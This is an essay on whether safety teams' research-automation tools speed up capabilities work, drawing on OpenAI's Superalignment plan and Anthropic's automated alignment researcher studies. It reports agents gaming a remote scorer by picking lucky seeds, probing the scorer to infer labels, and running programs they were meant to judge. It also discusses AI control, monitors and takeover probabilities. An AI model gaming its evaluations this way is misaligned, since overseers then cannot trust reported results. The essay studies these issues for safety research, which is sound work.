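# Capabilities spillover from safety teams' research automation tools

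## Safety teams, their research tools and the worry about reuse

A safety team at an AI company studies how the company's systems could cause serious harm and develops safeguards. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities and monitor what the models do in use. They also do alignment research, which tries to make a system pursue the aims its developers intend. Most of the company's other technical staff do capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more capable.

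Safety teams are small and have many experiments to run, so they write software to automate part of their research. Much of that software has little that is specific to safety. Capabilities researchers also write code, train models and compare scores, and a safety team's tools can often help them do so faster. Spillover is the use of a safety team's tools, tests or methods to speed up capabilities research.

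The problem is most serious at an unconcerned company, an AI developer whose leaders give little weight to the risk that its systems act against human intent. A few worried employees there might build tools to save themselves time, then find that the tools mostly helped everyone else. Most of the documented cases come from companies and institutes with large safety programmes, so conclusions about an unconcerned company have to be inferred from organisations that take the risk more seriously.

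### Few people, many experiments

The large AI companies do not publish the size of their safety teams. For *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson (2026) had the business intelligence firm Glass.ai estimate it from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai counted 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%. Mint's reprint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, gives the same count. The first three companies called the figure too low but offered none of their own, and Anthropic objected that safety work runs through all its key teams. The count may also be too high, since it includes temporary fellows and people who take part in bug bounties. Many of the other employees presumably work in sales, law or support rather than capabilities research.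 The estimate is rough, but only a very large error would close the gap between safety staff and the rest.

But safety teams also have a large volume of work to do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research, including safety research, into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Suppose a team wants a better monitor, a model that reads another model's actions and flags the suspicious ones. The team can vary the monitor's prompt, the fine-tuning recipe, the mix of training data and the number of monitors that vote. Five options for each give 625 combinations, and each combination must be tested on many kinds of task. None of these tests is hard, but a team of ten cannot run them all by hand.

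In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that better execution could bring a lot of progress in monitoring with almost no new insight. He also thinks safety teams will eventually have to automate some of their work, because safety is already neglected compared with capabilities, companies will automate capabilities work anyway, and people will struggle to make a superhuman system safe without help from AI. OpenAI published a plan to automate alignment research in 2022, and the idea has since become common. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues call it a leading proposal for aligning superintelligent AI, but they think it could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments.

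### Three kinds of tool

An agent scaffold is the software around a language model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. If a researcher asks why a training run crashed, a scaffold lets the model open the log, run a command, read the output and try something else, whereas the model alone can only produce text. The scaffold also stores the model's notes when the record of its work grows too long for it to process at once. Aider and Cursor, which let a language model work on a programmer's files, are widely used examples. Hobbhahn observes that they write better code as soon as a better model comes out, because nobody has to rebuild the scaffold.

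An evaluation harness gives a model tasks in a controlled setting and scores the results. In a small harness, for example, the model gets a folder of faulty code to repair and an instruction to leave one file alone. When the model stops, a few lines of code called the scorer check whether that file now contains a string it should not, and turn the result into a number. If someone replaces the scorer with a check on whether the repaired code passes its tests, the same harness measures programming skill.

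An experiment pipeline proposes, runs, scores and records machine-learning experiments with little human help. It can be used for hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing a method and keeping the changes that raise a score. A simple pipeline might rewrite a monitor's prompt twenty times overnight, try each version on the same recorded actions and keep the one that catches the most bad behaviour. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a far more ambitious version, in which AI systems developed methods to mitigate ten alignment failures, while tests of mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following checked for damage to the model's abilities. This approach worked on failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and may not carry over to open-ended research.

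One tool is often part of another. For example, a pipeline may start dozens of agents, each in its own scaffold, and use a harness to score their output.

How widely a tool can be reused depends partly on whether it automates a pipeline or research, a distinction Hobbhahn draws. In pipeline automation, software carries out a procedure that people have already worked out. His examples include labelling a model's internal features according to the inputs that activate them, which is repetitive work once someone has decided what a good label is. He expects such automation to grow in stages. For evaluations, a model first writes simple test questions, then builds complicated environments. Later, groups of agents maintain and improve those environments around the clock while humans decide which threats to test for. In the last stage, the agents make that decision too.

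Research automation hands over the research itself, including the ideas. Hobbhahn imagines it beginning with small chores, such as extending a list of examples, and moving on to well-defined projects of thirty minutes and then four hours, and at last to loosely defined projects that last for months. In 2025 he was much more sceptical that existing models could do this than that they could run fixed procedures. The experiments on ten alignment failures, published in August 2026, have overtaken part of that scepticism, at least for problems with a clear score. (The names are a little awkward: an experiment pipeline can belong on either side of Hobbhahn's line, depending on whether a person or a model chooses what to try next.)

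Hobbhahn describes pipeline automation as highly domain-specific, whereas the broad steps of research automation are similar in most domains. He draws no conclusion about spillover from this, but the difference suggests that research automation is more likely to spill over. Software that labels a model's features is of limited use to someone who wants a stronger model, but nearly anyone at the lab could use software that can take a research question, design an experiment and interpret the outcome.

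### Ten people on the inside

*Ten people on the inside* (Buck Shlegeris, 2025) gives the most detailed picture of a safety team at an unconcerned company. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, which studies AI control, measures meant to prevent catastrophe even if a model is trying to cause one. He sorts developers by how much care they would take. The most careful would want less than a 1% chance that their AIs escape in the first year of deployment. The company he describes is near the least careful end. It pays lip service to AI risk and does not take misalignment seriously, but ten of its employees do.

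Those ten employees can gather evidence of danger to change minds, put safety measures in place, or do alignment research in the hope of producing a model that people could reasonably trust. It helps that the company lets staff build what they like without much permission. However, they have very little political capital, and they keep their jobs only as long as tolerating them is less trouble than firing them. Whatever they install must therefore use few resources and require almost no effort from other staff, because the company will roll back anything that slows a colleague down. Tools used only within their own team can be as elaborate as they like.

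Research tools fit these limits fairly well. A scaffold or pipeline that only the ten people use doesn't burden the rest of the company, and it lets them use some of their compute for work they don't have the staff to do. But the same limits also give the team a reason to share its tools. One commenter on the post proposed safety measures that improve the main product, and another thought monitoring would be easier to introduce alongside analyses the company wanted anyway. If the team relies on sharing useful software to stay tolerated, some spillover will result.

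Shlegeris also advises that, when several companies are equally advanced and only some are careless, staff at the careless ones should concentrate on preventing a catastrophe at their own company and leave research for everyone's benefit to people elsewhere. A tool for monitoring the company's own models would then be worth more to the ten than a tool for general alignment research.

Shlegeris sometimes imagines that the safety team would have 3% of the company's compute. A commenter who had persuaded him to raise his estimate to that figure reasoned that ten people among roughly a thousand researchers would naively get 1%, but could obtain somewhat more because many of their requests would look sensible for reasons unrelated to misalignment. Another commenter, evidently Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind (a later reply calls him Rohin), also started from 1% but suggested about 0.3%, because the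 ten are not a compute-hungry capabilities team and the company presumably values their work less than that of its other researchers. A third commenter thought 3% would probably be more than OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which was 20% of the compute the company had secured up to then, spread over four years. OpenAI did not keep that promise. For a company that spends $10 billion a year on compute, 3%, 1% and 0.3% would be $300 million, $100 million and $30 million respectively. Shah did not think the choice among these figures mattered much, since a team could do useful safety work with 0.3%.

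Shah's larger objection was that almost every useful safety measure disrupts someone's workflow, with a partial exception for monitoring that reviews internal use of the models after the fact. He also doubted that ten safety researchers picked at random would accomplish much, though a well-chosen ten might. Shlegeris answered that Shah was generalising from Google, whose production systems are unusually complicated, but he agreed that some of the ten would need political skill that few safety researchers have. Another commenter added that the company might isolate its teams from one another, stop hiring people with concerns about safety, or let a small trusted group do the important work in secret with the help of AI.

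Shah returned to the theme in December 2025, in an interview with Rob Wiblin. He said that a model such as Google's Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once, and that a change made for safety disrupts other constraints in ways nobody foresaw. He advised outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile. Shah runs a safety team at a company that has paid for one for many years, and the work seems unlikely to be easier at companies whose leaders care less.

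Some evidence suggests that employees can have more influence than the ten-person scenario allows. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that elite researchers were leading a revolt inside frontier companies and reshaping OpenAI and Anthropic. Losing elite researchers hurts a company, though, and losing ten safety staff whom the leadership regards as a nuisance may not.

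Ryan Greenblatt, who developed many of these ideas with Shlegeris, later included a similar scenario in a wider scheme. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks situations by how much political will exists to reduce the risk. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work. In Plan B the US government secures one to three years, and in Plan C a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months for this work. Plan D has almost no institutional support. A small team inside the company uses limited compute to reduce the risk and to prepare for a plausibly safe handoff of the work to AI systems. In Plan E almost nobody is trying to reduce the risk. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at about 7% under Plan A, 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E, but has since come to think that moving from Plan D to Plan A would reduce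 the risk by less than those figures imply. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but the gap between D and E reflects a belief that a handful of people can reduce the risk considerably. A team preparing a handoff will need automated research more than a team that only installs low-effort safeguards.

### The worry as an argument

The case against building the tools runs as follows.

1. A tool that speeds up safety research also speeds up capabilities research, with little or no change. (Empirical.)
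2. The company owns the tool and decides who uses it. (Ownership follows from ordinary terms of employment. Whether capabilities staff would in fact adopt the tool is empirical.)
3. Without the safety team's work, the company would have had an equivalent tool only later. (Empirical. The length of the wait is the counterfactual delay.)
4. Capabilities staff greatly outnumber safety staff and control more compute. (Empirical.)
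5. Capabilities research may therefore gain more from the tool than safety research does. (An inference from the four steps above.)
6. Dangerous capabilities may therefore arrive sooner, with less safety work behind them. (A further inference, which needs to know how large the two gains are.)

Researchers disagree about how general the tools are. Shah told Wiblin that the alignment research he favours, which studies what goes wrong in present models and fixes it by experiment, looks very much like capabilities research. An AI system that accelerates one should accelerate the other if the compute is available, although he thought the differences were still large at the end of 2025. *ReSI* (2026), a proposal for AI systems that repeatedly improve a model's safety, likewise treats automated alignment research as the same process that general research agents follow, applied to safety. Chan and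 colleagues suggest that automation could help capabilities more because safety is harder to measure, partly since a model may hide its misbehaviour. They also note that there is little evidence on whether safety teams and other teams gain equally from AI tools. If they are right about measurement, a shared tool would help capabilities staff more even if the two groups were the same size.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) predicts that companies will have extremely strong incentives to use automated researchers to improve their own models' capabilities, and adds that none has published a detailed plan for using them that outsiders could audit. But companies may not need their safety teams' software to do this. Hobbhahn expects that most developers already have automatic pipelines for improving capabilities, such as one that makes a smaller, nearly as capable copy of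 each new model. *Building AI Research Fleets* (2025), which urges safety researchers to automate, describes the leading companies as already building infrastructure for automated research at scale, and a commenter there expected safety researchers mostly to learn from them. An unconcerned company that lags behind the leaders might be less well equipped.

Even a sound inference to the fifth step would leave open whether the ten people should build the tool. What they care about is the balance: how much useful safety work they and others finish before dangerous capabilities arrive. In the simplest case it is a product,

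balance = rate of useful safety work × time until dangerous capabilities arrive.

A tool can speed up a safety team's work while spillover shortens the time available for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team finishes 10 units of work a month and has 20 months, for a total of 200 units. A tool raises its output to 15 units a month. The total rises to 240 units if spillover cuts the time to 16 months, but falls to 180 if it cuts the time to 12 months. In both cases, the tool may have saved capabilities staff far more hours than it saved safety staff.

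The definition counts only useful safety work, which excludes a finished technique that the company refuses to install. It also excludes a safety result that is persuasive but wrong, which is the outcome that Bowkis and colleagues fear from automated alignment research. A safeguard that arrives after the danger it was meant to address does not count either, however many other safeguards the team produced that year.

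## OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research

The first long public argument about this kind of spillover concerned OpenAI. In March 2022 Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, proposed building an AI system that could do alignment research. Over the following year, critics asked what would stop the rest of the company from using it for capabilities research.

Leike set out the idea on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He called the system a minimal viable product for alignment, after the start-up practice of releasing the simplest useful version of a product. He argued that people might never solve the whole alignment problem unaided, but they might build a system just capable and trustworthy enough to speed up the research, and then use it to align a more capable successor. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work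 faster and try more ideas at once. Leike thought that the field had more good projects than researchers to pursue them. If software could pursue them, a company could turn money and computing power into alignment progress.

The proposal relies on people recognising good alignment research when a machine produces it. Leike expected this to be easier than doing the research. He added that if people couldn't judge a machine's proposals, they would have the same trouble with other people's.

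OpenAI made the idea part of its published strategy in August 2022. The strategy, *Our approach to alignment research*, has three parts: train models on human feedback, train models to help people evaluate other models, and train models to do alignment research. The second part had already produced some results. For example, people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they read critical comments written by a model. For the third part, OpenAI expected its researchers to spend more and more of their time reviewing work by AI systems, and planned to give outside alignment researchers access to the first model that could help them. It conceded that the least capable model able to help might already be too dangerous if it was not properly aligned.

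### Leike's reply and the critics

Leike himself had raised the spillover problem in March 2022, when he wrote that a system very similar to the one he wanted might speed up AI progress more than alignment progress. Alignment researchers who run experiments spend most of their time on the same tasks as other machine-learning researchers, so by the time an assistant could contribute much to alignment, machine-learning research might be getting automated too. But he thought this automation would very likely happen whatever his team did, and that the main obstacle to it was how capable the models were. If so, his project would not change the overall rate of AI progress.

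Jeffrey Ladish (2023), in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, found this reply strange. If powerful research assistants already existed, alignment researchers might as well use them, but that didn't explain why it was fine for OpenAI to build one. Ladish thought it highly unlikely that anyone could make an assistant that was useful for alignment research but not for AI research in general. If a model helped the alignment team with interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system, the rest of the company could ask how much it would speed up their own work. Ladish also thought a powerful unaligned system was much easier to build than an aligned one, so even if an assistant helped both kinds of research equally, the unaligned system could still come first.

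Ladish saw two ways for OpenAI to avoid this problem. It could build a system that helped alignment research more than capabilities research, or it could build one that helped capabilities research more and use it only for alignment. The second option would take considerable security and operational competence, and Ladish wanted OpenAI to say so if that was the plan. He expected that product incentives would otherwise push companies to use their research tools to speed up everything.

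An earlier critique, *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* (December 2022), gave further reasons to expect this. It estimated that about 100 OpenAI researchers worked mainly on capabilities and 30 mainly on alignment. If a rival was only a few months behind, OpenAI would risk losing its lead by reserving its best assistant for alignment. Capabilities work could also be mistaken for alignment work. A researcher whose assistant had doubled the speed of alignment research might think that a slightly bigger model would make it ten times as fast, and build one. The demand for a more capable system would then come from the safety team, even if capabilities researchers borrowed none of its tools.

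### Would it have happened anyway?

Leike replied that companies would automate machine-learning research without his team's help, and that the team's work would not make this happen sooner. The first claim can be true even if the second is false, and critics were mostly worried that the team's work would speed up automation.

The second claim is plausible if better models are the only thing missing. In the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike said that his job was to get a capable model to do alignment research as people intended, and to find out whether they could trust it. He said he was not working on making models smart enough to do the research, because plenty of others were and they would succeed.

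But OpenAI's own results suggest that this second job can also make a model much more useful. The company trained InstructGPT, an early model that followed instructions, by having people rate its answers. People preferred it to a model 100 times larger without this training, and the training took less than 2% of the compute used to create GPT-3, the underlying model. OpenAI presented this as a success for alignment, which it was, but the training also turned an existing model into a better product with little additional compute. Training a model to be a good alignment researcher might similarly make it more useful for other research.

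The first claim has held up well, judging by the infrastructure that *Building AI Research Fleets* described in 2025. But 2025 was about three years after Leike's post, and a tool that brought such infrastructure a year sooner would have mattered.

The harm from an early tool depends on how long the company would otherwise have waited for an equivalent. Suppose a safety team's tool doubles the speed of capabilities research, and the company would have had an equivalent six months later. With the tool, capabilities staff do a year's work in those six months. Without it, they do half a year's work, then get their own tool and do the other half in three months. The safety team has brought dangerous capabilities forward by three months. Even a tool that made research infinitely fast could not bring them forward by more than six.

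If the safety team could use the company's tool once it arrived, a shorter wait for that tool also reduces the benefit of building one early. Suppose the team finishes 10 units of work a month, or 15 with a tool, and dangerous capabilities will arrive in 20 months if it builds nothing. If it waits 6 months for the company's tool, it works the other 14 at the faster rate and finishes 270 units. If it builds its own now, dangerous capabilities arrive 3 months sooner, so it works 17 months at the faster rate and finishes 255. A different wait would change the size of the loss in this example, but building early would still do harm, because the tool helps capabilities research more than safety research. The argument that "it would happen anyway" is then a reason to think the decision matters less, but it doesn't justify building the tool.

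But if the company's tool would have been useless for safety work, the team would finish only 200 units by waiting, against 255 by building. So a tool can help capabilities research more than safety research and still be worth building, provided the safety team has no other way to get the help.

Ladish accepted that such a tool could do more good than harm, though he struggled to imagine how. He cited Nate Soares, a researcher sceptical of OpenAI's plan, who had argued that some necessary parts of alignment research may be very hard to speed up in calendar time. If a problem needs two years of thought however good the software is, losing three months does more harm than the example suggests. Leike, by contrast, wrote in December 2022 that compute drives progress in machine learning more than research does, and he later told Filan that large training runs usually take a few months. Doubling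 the speed of capabilities researchers would then less than double the speed of progress, and the safety team would lose less time.

### Work that people can check

Ladish's first solution was a tool that favours alignment research, and Leike's plan came to rely on something similar. Leike told Filan that he sorted his team's tasks into two categories. The first was ordinary machine-learning work, such as coding experiments, running them and looking at the results, which he expected the field to automate anyway. The second was the rest of alignment research, including choosing which experiments to run, and his team's job was to automate this. He thought the second category contained a lot of work, because experts still disagreed about which directions were promising.

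That disagreement also makes the second bucket hard to automate safely. Ladish listed ten well-known pieces of alignment research and predicted that alignment researchers would disagree about which were valuable. If experts can't agree about one another's work, they may not be able to tell whether an AI system's work is any good. Like Chan and colleagues, *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* considered progress easier to measure in capabilities research than in alignment research, and guessed that capabilities research would also be easier to automate.

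In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) took up Leike's idea of a minimal viable product and asked which alignment work people could evaluate. Much of this work is empirical and looks to him like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He is fairly optimistic about this part, although it is harder to judge than a task where success means a number goes up. He also expects market pressure to help, since companies will want reliable ways to check automated work in other sciences. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate because it has to rely on thinking a question through, as philosophy and futurism do, and people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement there. Carlsmith considers it quite possible that the attempt to automate alignment research will fail, but thinks people should try extremely hard to make it work.

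Carlsmith was writing about safety, not spillover, but his division makes Ladish's first way out look harder. The alignment work that is safest to automate is the work most like ordinary machine learning, so capabilities staff can most easily reuse the tools built for it. If market pressure leads companies to build the same tools, the counterfactual delay for those tools should also be short. Conceptual work is less useful to capabilities researchers, but a company that automated it would have trouble telling good results from bad ones.

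Some tasks avoid both problems. One is labelling a model's internal features. Leike's team published a way to automate this in 2023. The researchers had found a neuron that became active on text related to Canada. Leike said a researcher can check such a label by writing new passages about Canada and about similar subjects, then seeing whether the neuron responds only to the ones about Canada. The work is empirical and easy to repeat thousands of times. It could still help capabilities staff if the labels revealed why a model performs badly. Leike's other example was a system that proves mathematical theorems, which he considered pretty safe and clearly useful for alignment. *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* agreed, but noted that people would still have to find the right theorems to prove.

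### Keeping the option open

A commenter on Ladish's post offered a different defence of the plan, imagining an OpenAI where most staff care little about alignment and the alignment team can neither slow the company down nor change its direction. Even then, the commenter argued, the team could work out how to automate alignment research, so that the company could do a lot of it quickly if its attitude later changed, perhaps after a frightening incident. The commenter did not literally believe this picture of OpenAI and called the plan a bad one, but thought it might be among the best available to the few people with a position inside the company.

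Shlegeris's ten employees are in much the same position, so the argument matters more for them than it did for OpenAI. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* gives it some support, arguing that the amount of research a cautious group could safely automate depends on how well it has prepared. Without that preparation, a company that suddenly wanted to be careful would have to start from nothing.

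However, the company decides how the tool is used. Capabilities staff can use it as soon as it works, whereas the change of attitude may come years later or not at all. The argument is therefore stronger for preparations that take a long time and have few other uses, such as a collection of labelled examples of models misbehaving, than for a general research agent that the company could build in a few months once it wanted one.

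Leike made a related argument in December 2022, writing that once software did much of the research, a company could easily move GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, from capabilities to alignment. He wrote that asking for more chips would be much easier than asking colleagues to stop something they were excited about. A commenter on Ladish's post found this worrying because it suggested that the alignment team lacked the standing to stop anything. *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* argued that asking for chips would probably not be enough, because if the same assistants could do capabilities research, someone would still have to ask other teams not to use them for it.

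### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* described the goal as building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and running it on vast amounts of compute to work out how to align superintelligence, AI much smarter than people. The team gave itself four years. It planned to search automatically for problems in the automated researcher's behaviour and internal workings, and to train some models to be misaligned on purpose to test whether its methods detected the misalignment.

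Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, restated the worry about reuse in its strongest form. He argued that a human-level alignment researcher would also be a human-level capabilities researcher, so the project might in effect be capabilities research, whatever its leaders intended. He still praised OpenAI for promising far more compute than anyone had expected.

Leike answered the worry by telling Filan that many more people work on capabilities than on alignment, so if both groups benefit equally from automation, alignment gains more. This is right if each group gets the same number of AI workers. If OpenAI's 30 alignment researchers and its 100 capabilities researchers each got 100 AI workers, alignment labour would more than quadruple and capabilities labour would double. But AI workers run on chips, and the company decides who gets the chips, so Leike's argument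 holds only if alignment gets a large share of the compute. If the company can run 1,000 AI workers and alignment gets a fifth of them, alignment labour grows almost eightfold and capabilities labour ninefold. If alignment gets a twentieth, its labour grows less than threefold and capabilities labour more than tenfold.

The team never got that share, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, even though its total use never came close to 20% of what the company had secured. The leaders also routinely refused requests for extra capacity between quarterly budgets. One source said the team never learned how the company would count the 20%, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the last year.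 Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to his questions, but Leike wrote publicly after resigning that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

Most of the sources said the team had the most trouble getting compute after November 2023, when Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever never returned to work, and he had been the only member of the team with enough influence to argue successfully for compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Either way, asking for resources was much harder than Leike had expected in 2022, even though OpenAI had publicly promised them.

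In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team ten months after announcing it, moving the remaining staff of about 25 to other groups. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that its safety work would focus much more on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. This is a problem for the option argument, because keeping a tool ready in case attitudes change also requires keeping a team that knows how to use it.

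The team's best-known published result was a set of experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI had promised to share the results of the work broadly, including with developers of other models, and Mowshowitz had warned that it would be hard to know what to withhold. Kahn reported what happened to the team's people and chips, but not what happened to its unpublished software. OpenAI presumably kept that software and most of the people who understood it, and could have moved both to capabilities work. But with so little compute, the team had little chance to build the automated researcher that worried its critics. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he continued to argue for building one.

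## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In 2026 Anthropic published two studies that put a limited version of Leike's plan into practice. In April, Leike and four colleagues described a team of AI agents that spent five days raising a score on one alignment problem, with very little human direction. In August, an overlapping group applied the same approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour. Safety researchers built both pipelines for safety research and documented them in unusual detail, which makes it possible to assess which parts a capabilities team could use.

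### Learning from a weaker teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had the agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, a problem OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied in 2023. People may one day have to train AI systems much smarter than themselves, using feedback that contains human mistakes. Researchers simulate this with two existing models. A weak "teacher" model labels some examples, and a stronger "student" model trains on those labels. A student that merely copies the teacher will also learn its mistakes, so researchers hope the student will use what it has already learned to do better.

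In the main task, the models read two chatbot replies and predicted which one people preferred. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. The agents tried to raise a number called performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. In a hypothetical case where the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points between the teacher and the ceiling, for a score of 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23.

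They then started nine agents, each running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated environment where it could write code and train models. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code to a common store so they could build on each other's work. To test an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a remote scorer, which held the correct answers and returned only the score. The researchers followed the experiments on a dashboard.

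Each agent also received a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight than others. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a lower score, though still almost triple the human score. More detailed instructions made results worse in development runs, where agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing did worse than agents that could run a small experiment first and then decide what to do next.

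After 800 agent-hours the best score was 0.97. The experiment cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour.

### How far the April result carried

The comparison with 0.23 overstates the agents' advantage. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours against the agents' 800, and they were tuning old methods while the agents were free to look for new ones. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid the researchers in its August study, 112 hours would cost about $17,000. On these assumptions, the agents cost about as much as the researchers but made much more progress, and using them freed two researchers for other work.

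The agents could also submit as many answers as they liked, which let them exploit quirks of the test. One trained its model repeatedly with different random seeds, kept the version that scored best by chance, and used it to train the next. Others worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. On a coding task where the model was supposed to judge whether a program was correct, agents ran the program instead. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the study, reports that the researchers, none of whom had predicted these tricks, detected and disqualified such entries.

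Data that wasn't used to discover a method provides a better test of it. On new tasks, the best method scored 0.94 for checking mathematics and 0.47 for checking code, which was still twice the human result. Another successful method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse.

The researchers also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's production training systems. The half-point gain was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method had failed in production, and Anthropic also calls the tested idea the agents' most effective method. But according to the technical write-up by Wen and colleagues, that idea had scored 0.78, well short of the best method's 0.97, so the best method may never have been tested in production. Wen and colleagues suspect that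 they applied the idea too crudely, but they also think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents started with.

### The August loop

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, covered the ten alignment failures mentioned in the first section. They asked whether agents could train misbehaviour out of small open models, which anyone can download. Each run of their pipeline dealt with one failure, as follows.

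1. Four agents survey the published research. For each relevant method they write an entry detailed enough for another agent to reproduce it.
2. Five research agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, receive a briefing that defines the failure, names the benchmarks and gives the model's present scores. Each agent reads the survey and the leaderboard, searches the web and chooses a method.
3. The agent describes its method in a short paper before it has any results. The pipeline locks this paper, so the agent can't rewrite its reasoning afterwards to fit the score.
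4. A monitor reads the code. It rejects any method that trains on benchmark data or on the output of a stronger model. Another monitor checks that the code does what the paper describes.
5. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
6. A separate evaluator scores the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks, and checks that it has not lost too much general ability.
7. The pipeline posts the score and the code for all five agents to see. The agent begins again in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what it has already tried.

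The agents continue for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop rising.

For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. It combines these shares using the geometric mean, which penalizes uneven progress. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third has an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of 32%. If it makes no progress on any one benchmark, its total is zero.

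The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
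| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

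For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The researchers then checked the methods with Petri, an open-source auditing tool. In a Petri audit, one AI model invents a situation that might provoke bad behaviour and talks to the model under test for several turns. An AI judge then rates the tested model's worst behaviour from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). These audits are harder to prepare for than a fixed list of questions, and the agents in these runs were not optimising for them. In three-turn audits, the winning method for prompt injection cut the rating from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception, the rating fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, just over a quarter of the way to the best possible score. The same method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks, so high benchmark scores overstated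 the improvement in at least this case.

The check on general ability was also fairly weak. It used samples of 200 to 300 questions from three public benchmarks: MMLU for college-level knowledge, GSM8K for school mathematics and IFEval for following instructions. With samples this small, it could miss a loss of up to about 11 to 13 points. IFEval scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Anthropic announced that the fixes did not degrade capabilities. The later version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, uses the more cautious phrase "largely preserving". Capabilities researchers would have little use for a fix that makes a model worse at following instructions, so they are more likely to want the pipeline than the methods it found.

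### Twenty-eight researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 human researchers to compare with the agents on seven of the ten failures. The researchers had an average of two and a half years in technical AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 in total. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

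The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average. On jailbreaks, their best method closed 67% of the gap, compared with 10% for the best human idea that passed the check on general ability. On sycophancy, the figures were 26% and 12%. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher.

But the people had only one attempt each. They never saw a score and couldn't fix a method that narrowly failed, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts at each failure, so it would look good partly by luck. The scoring rule made this worse, because an idea scored zero if it improved two benchmarks but left a third unchanged, or if it failed the ability check. Every human idea scored zero on social bias and reward hacking, though some may still have been useful. The authors decline to treat this as a direct comparison.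 They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine what the agents find.

Starting the agents from the human ideas did not help either, as the agents reached similar scores in 30 runs with a human idea and 30 without. The people in this study contributed most by deciding what to measure.

### Which parts did the work

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the pipeline one at a time and repeated the sycophancy run. The full pipeline closed 23.3% of the gap after 150 methods. Without the forum and leaderboard, which let the agents see one another's results, it closed 17.1%. With no internet access, the agents closed 20.7%, or 29.4% when given a literature survey prepared in advance.

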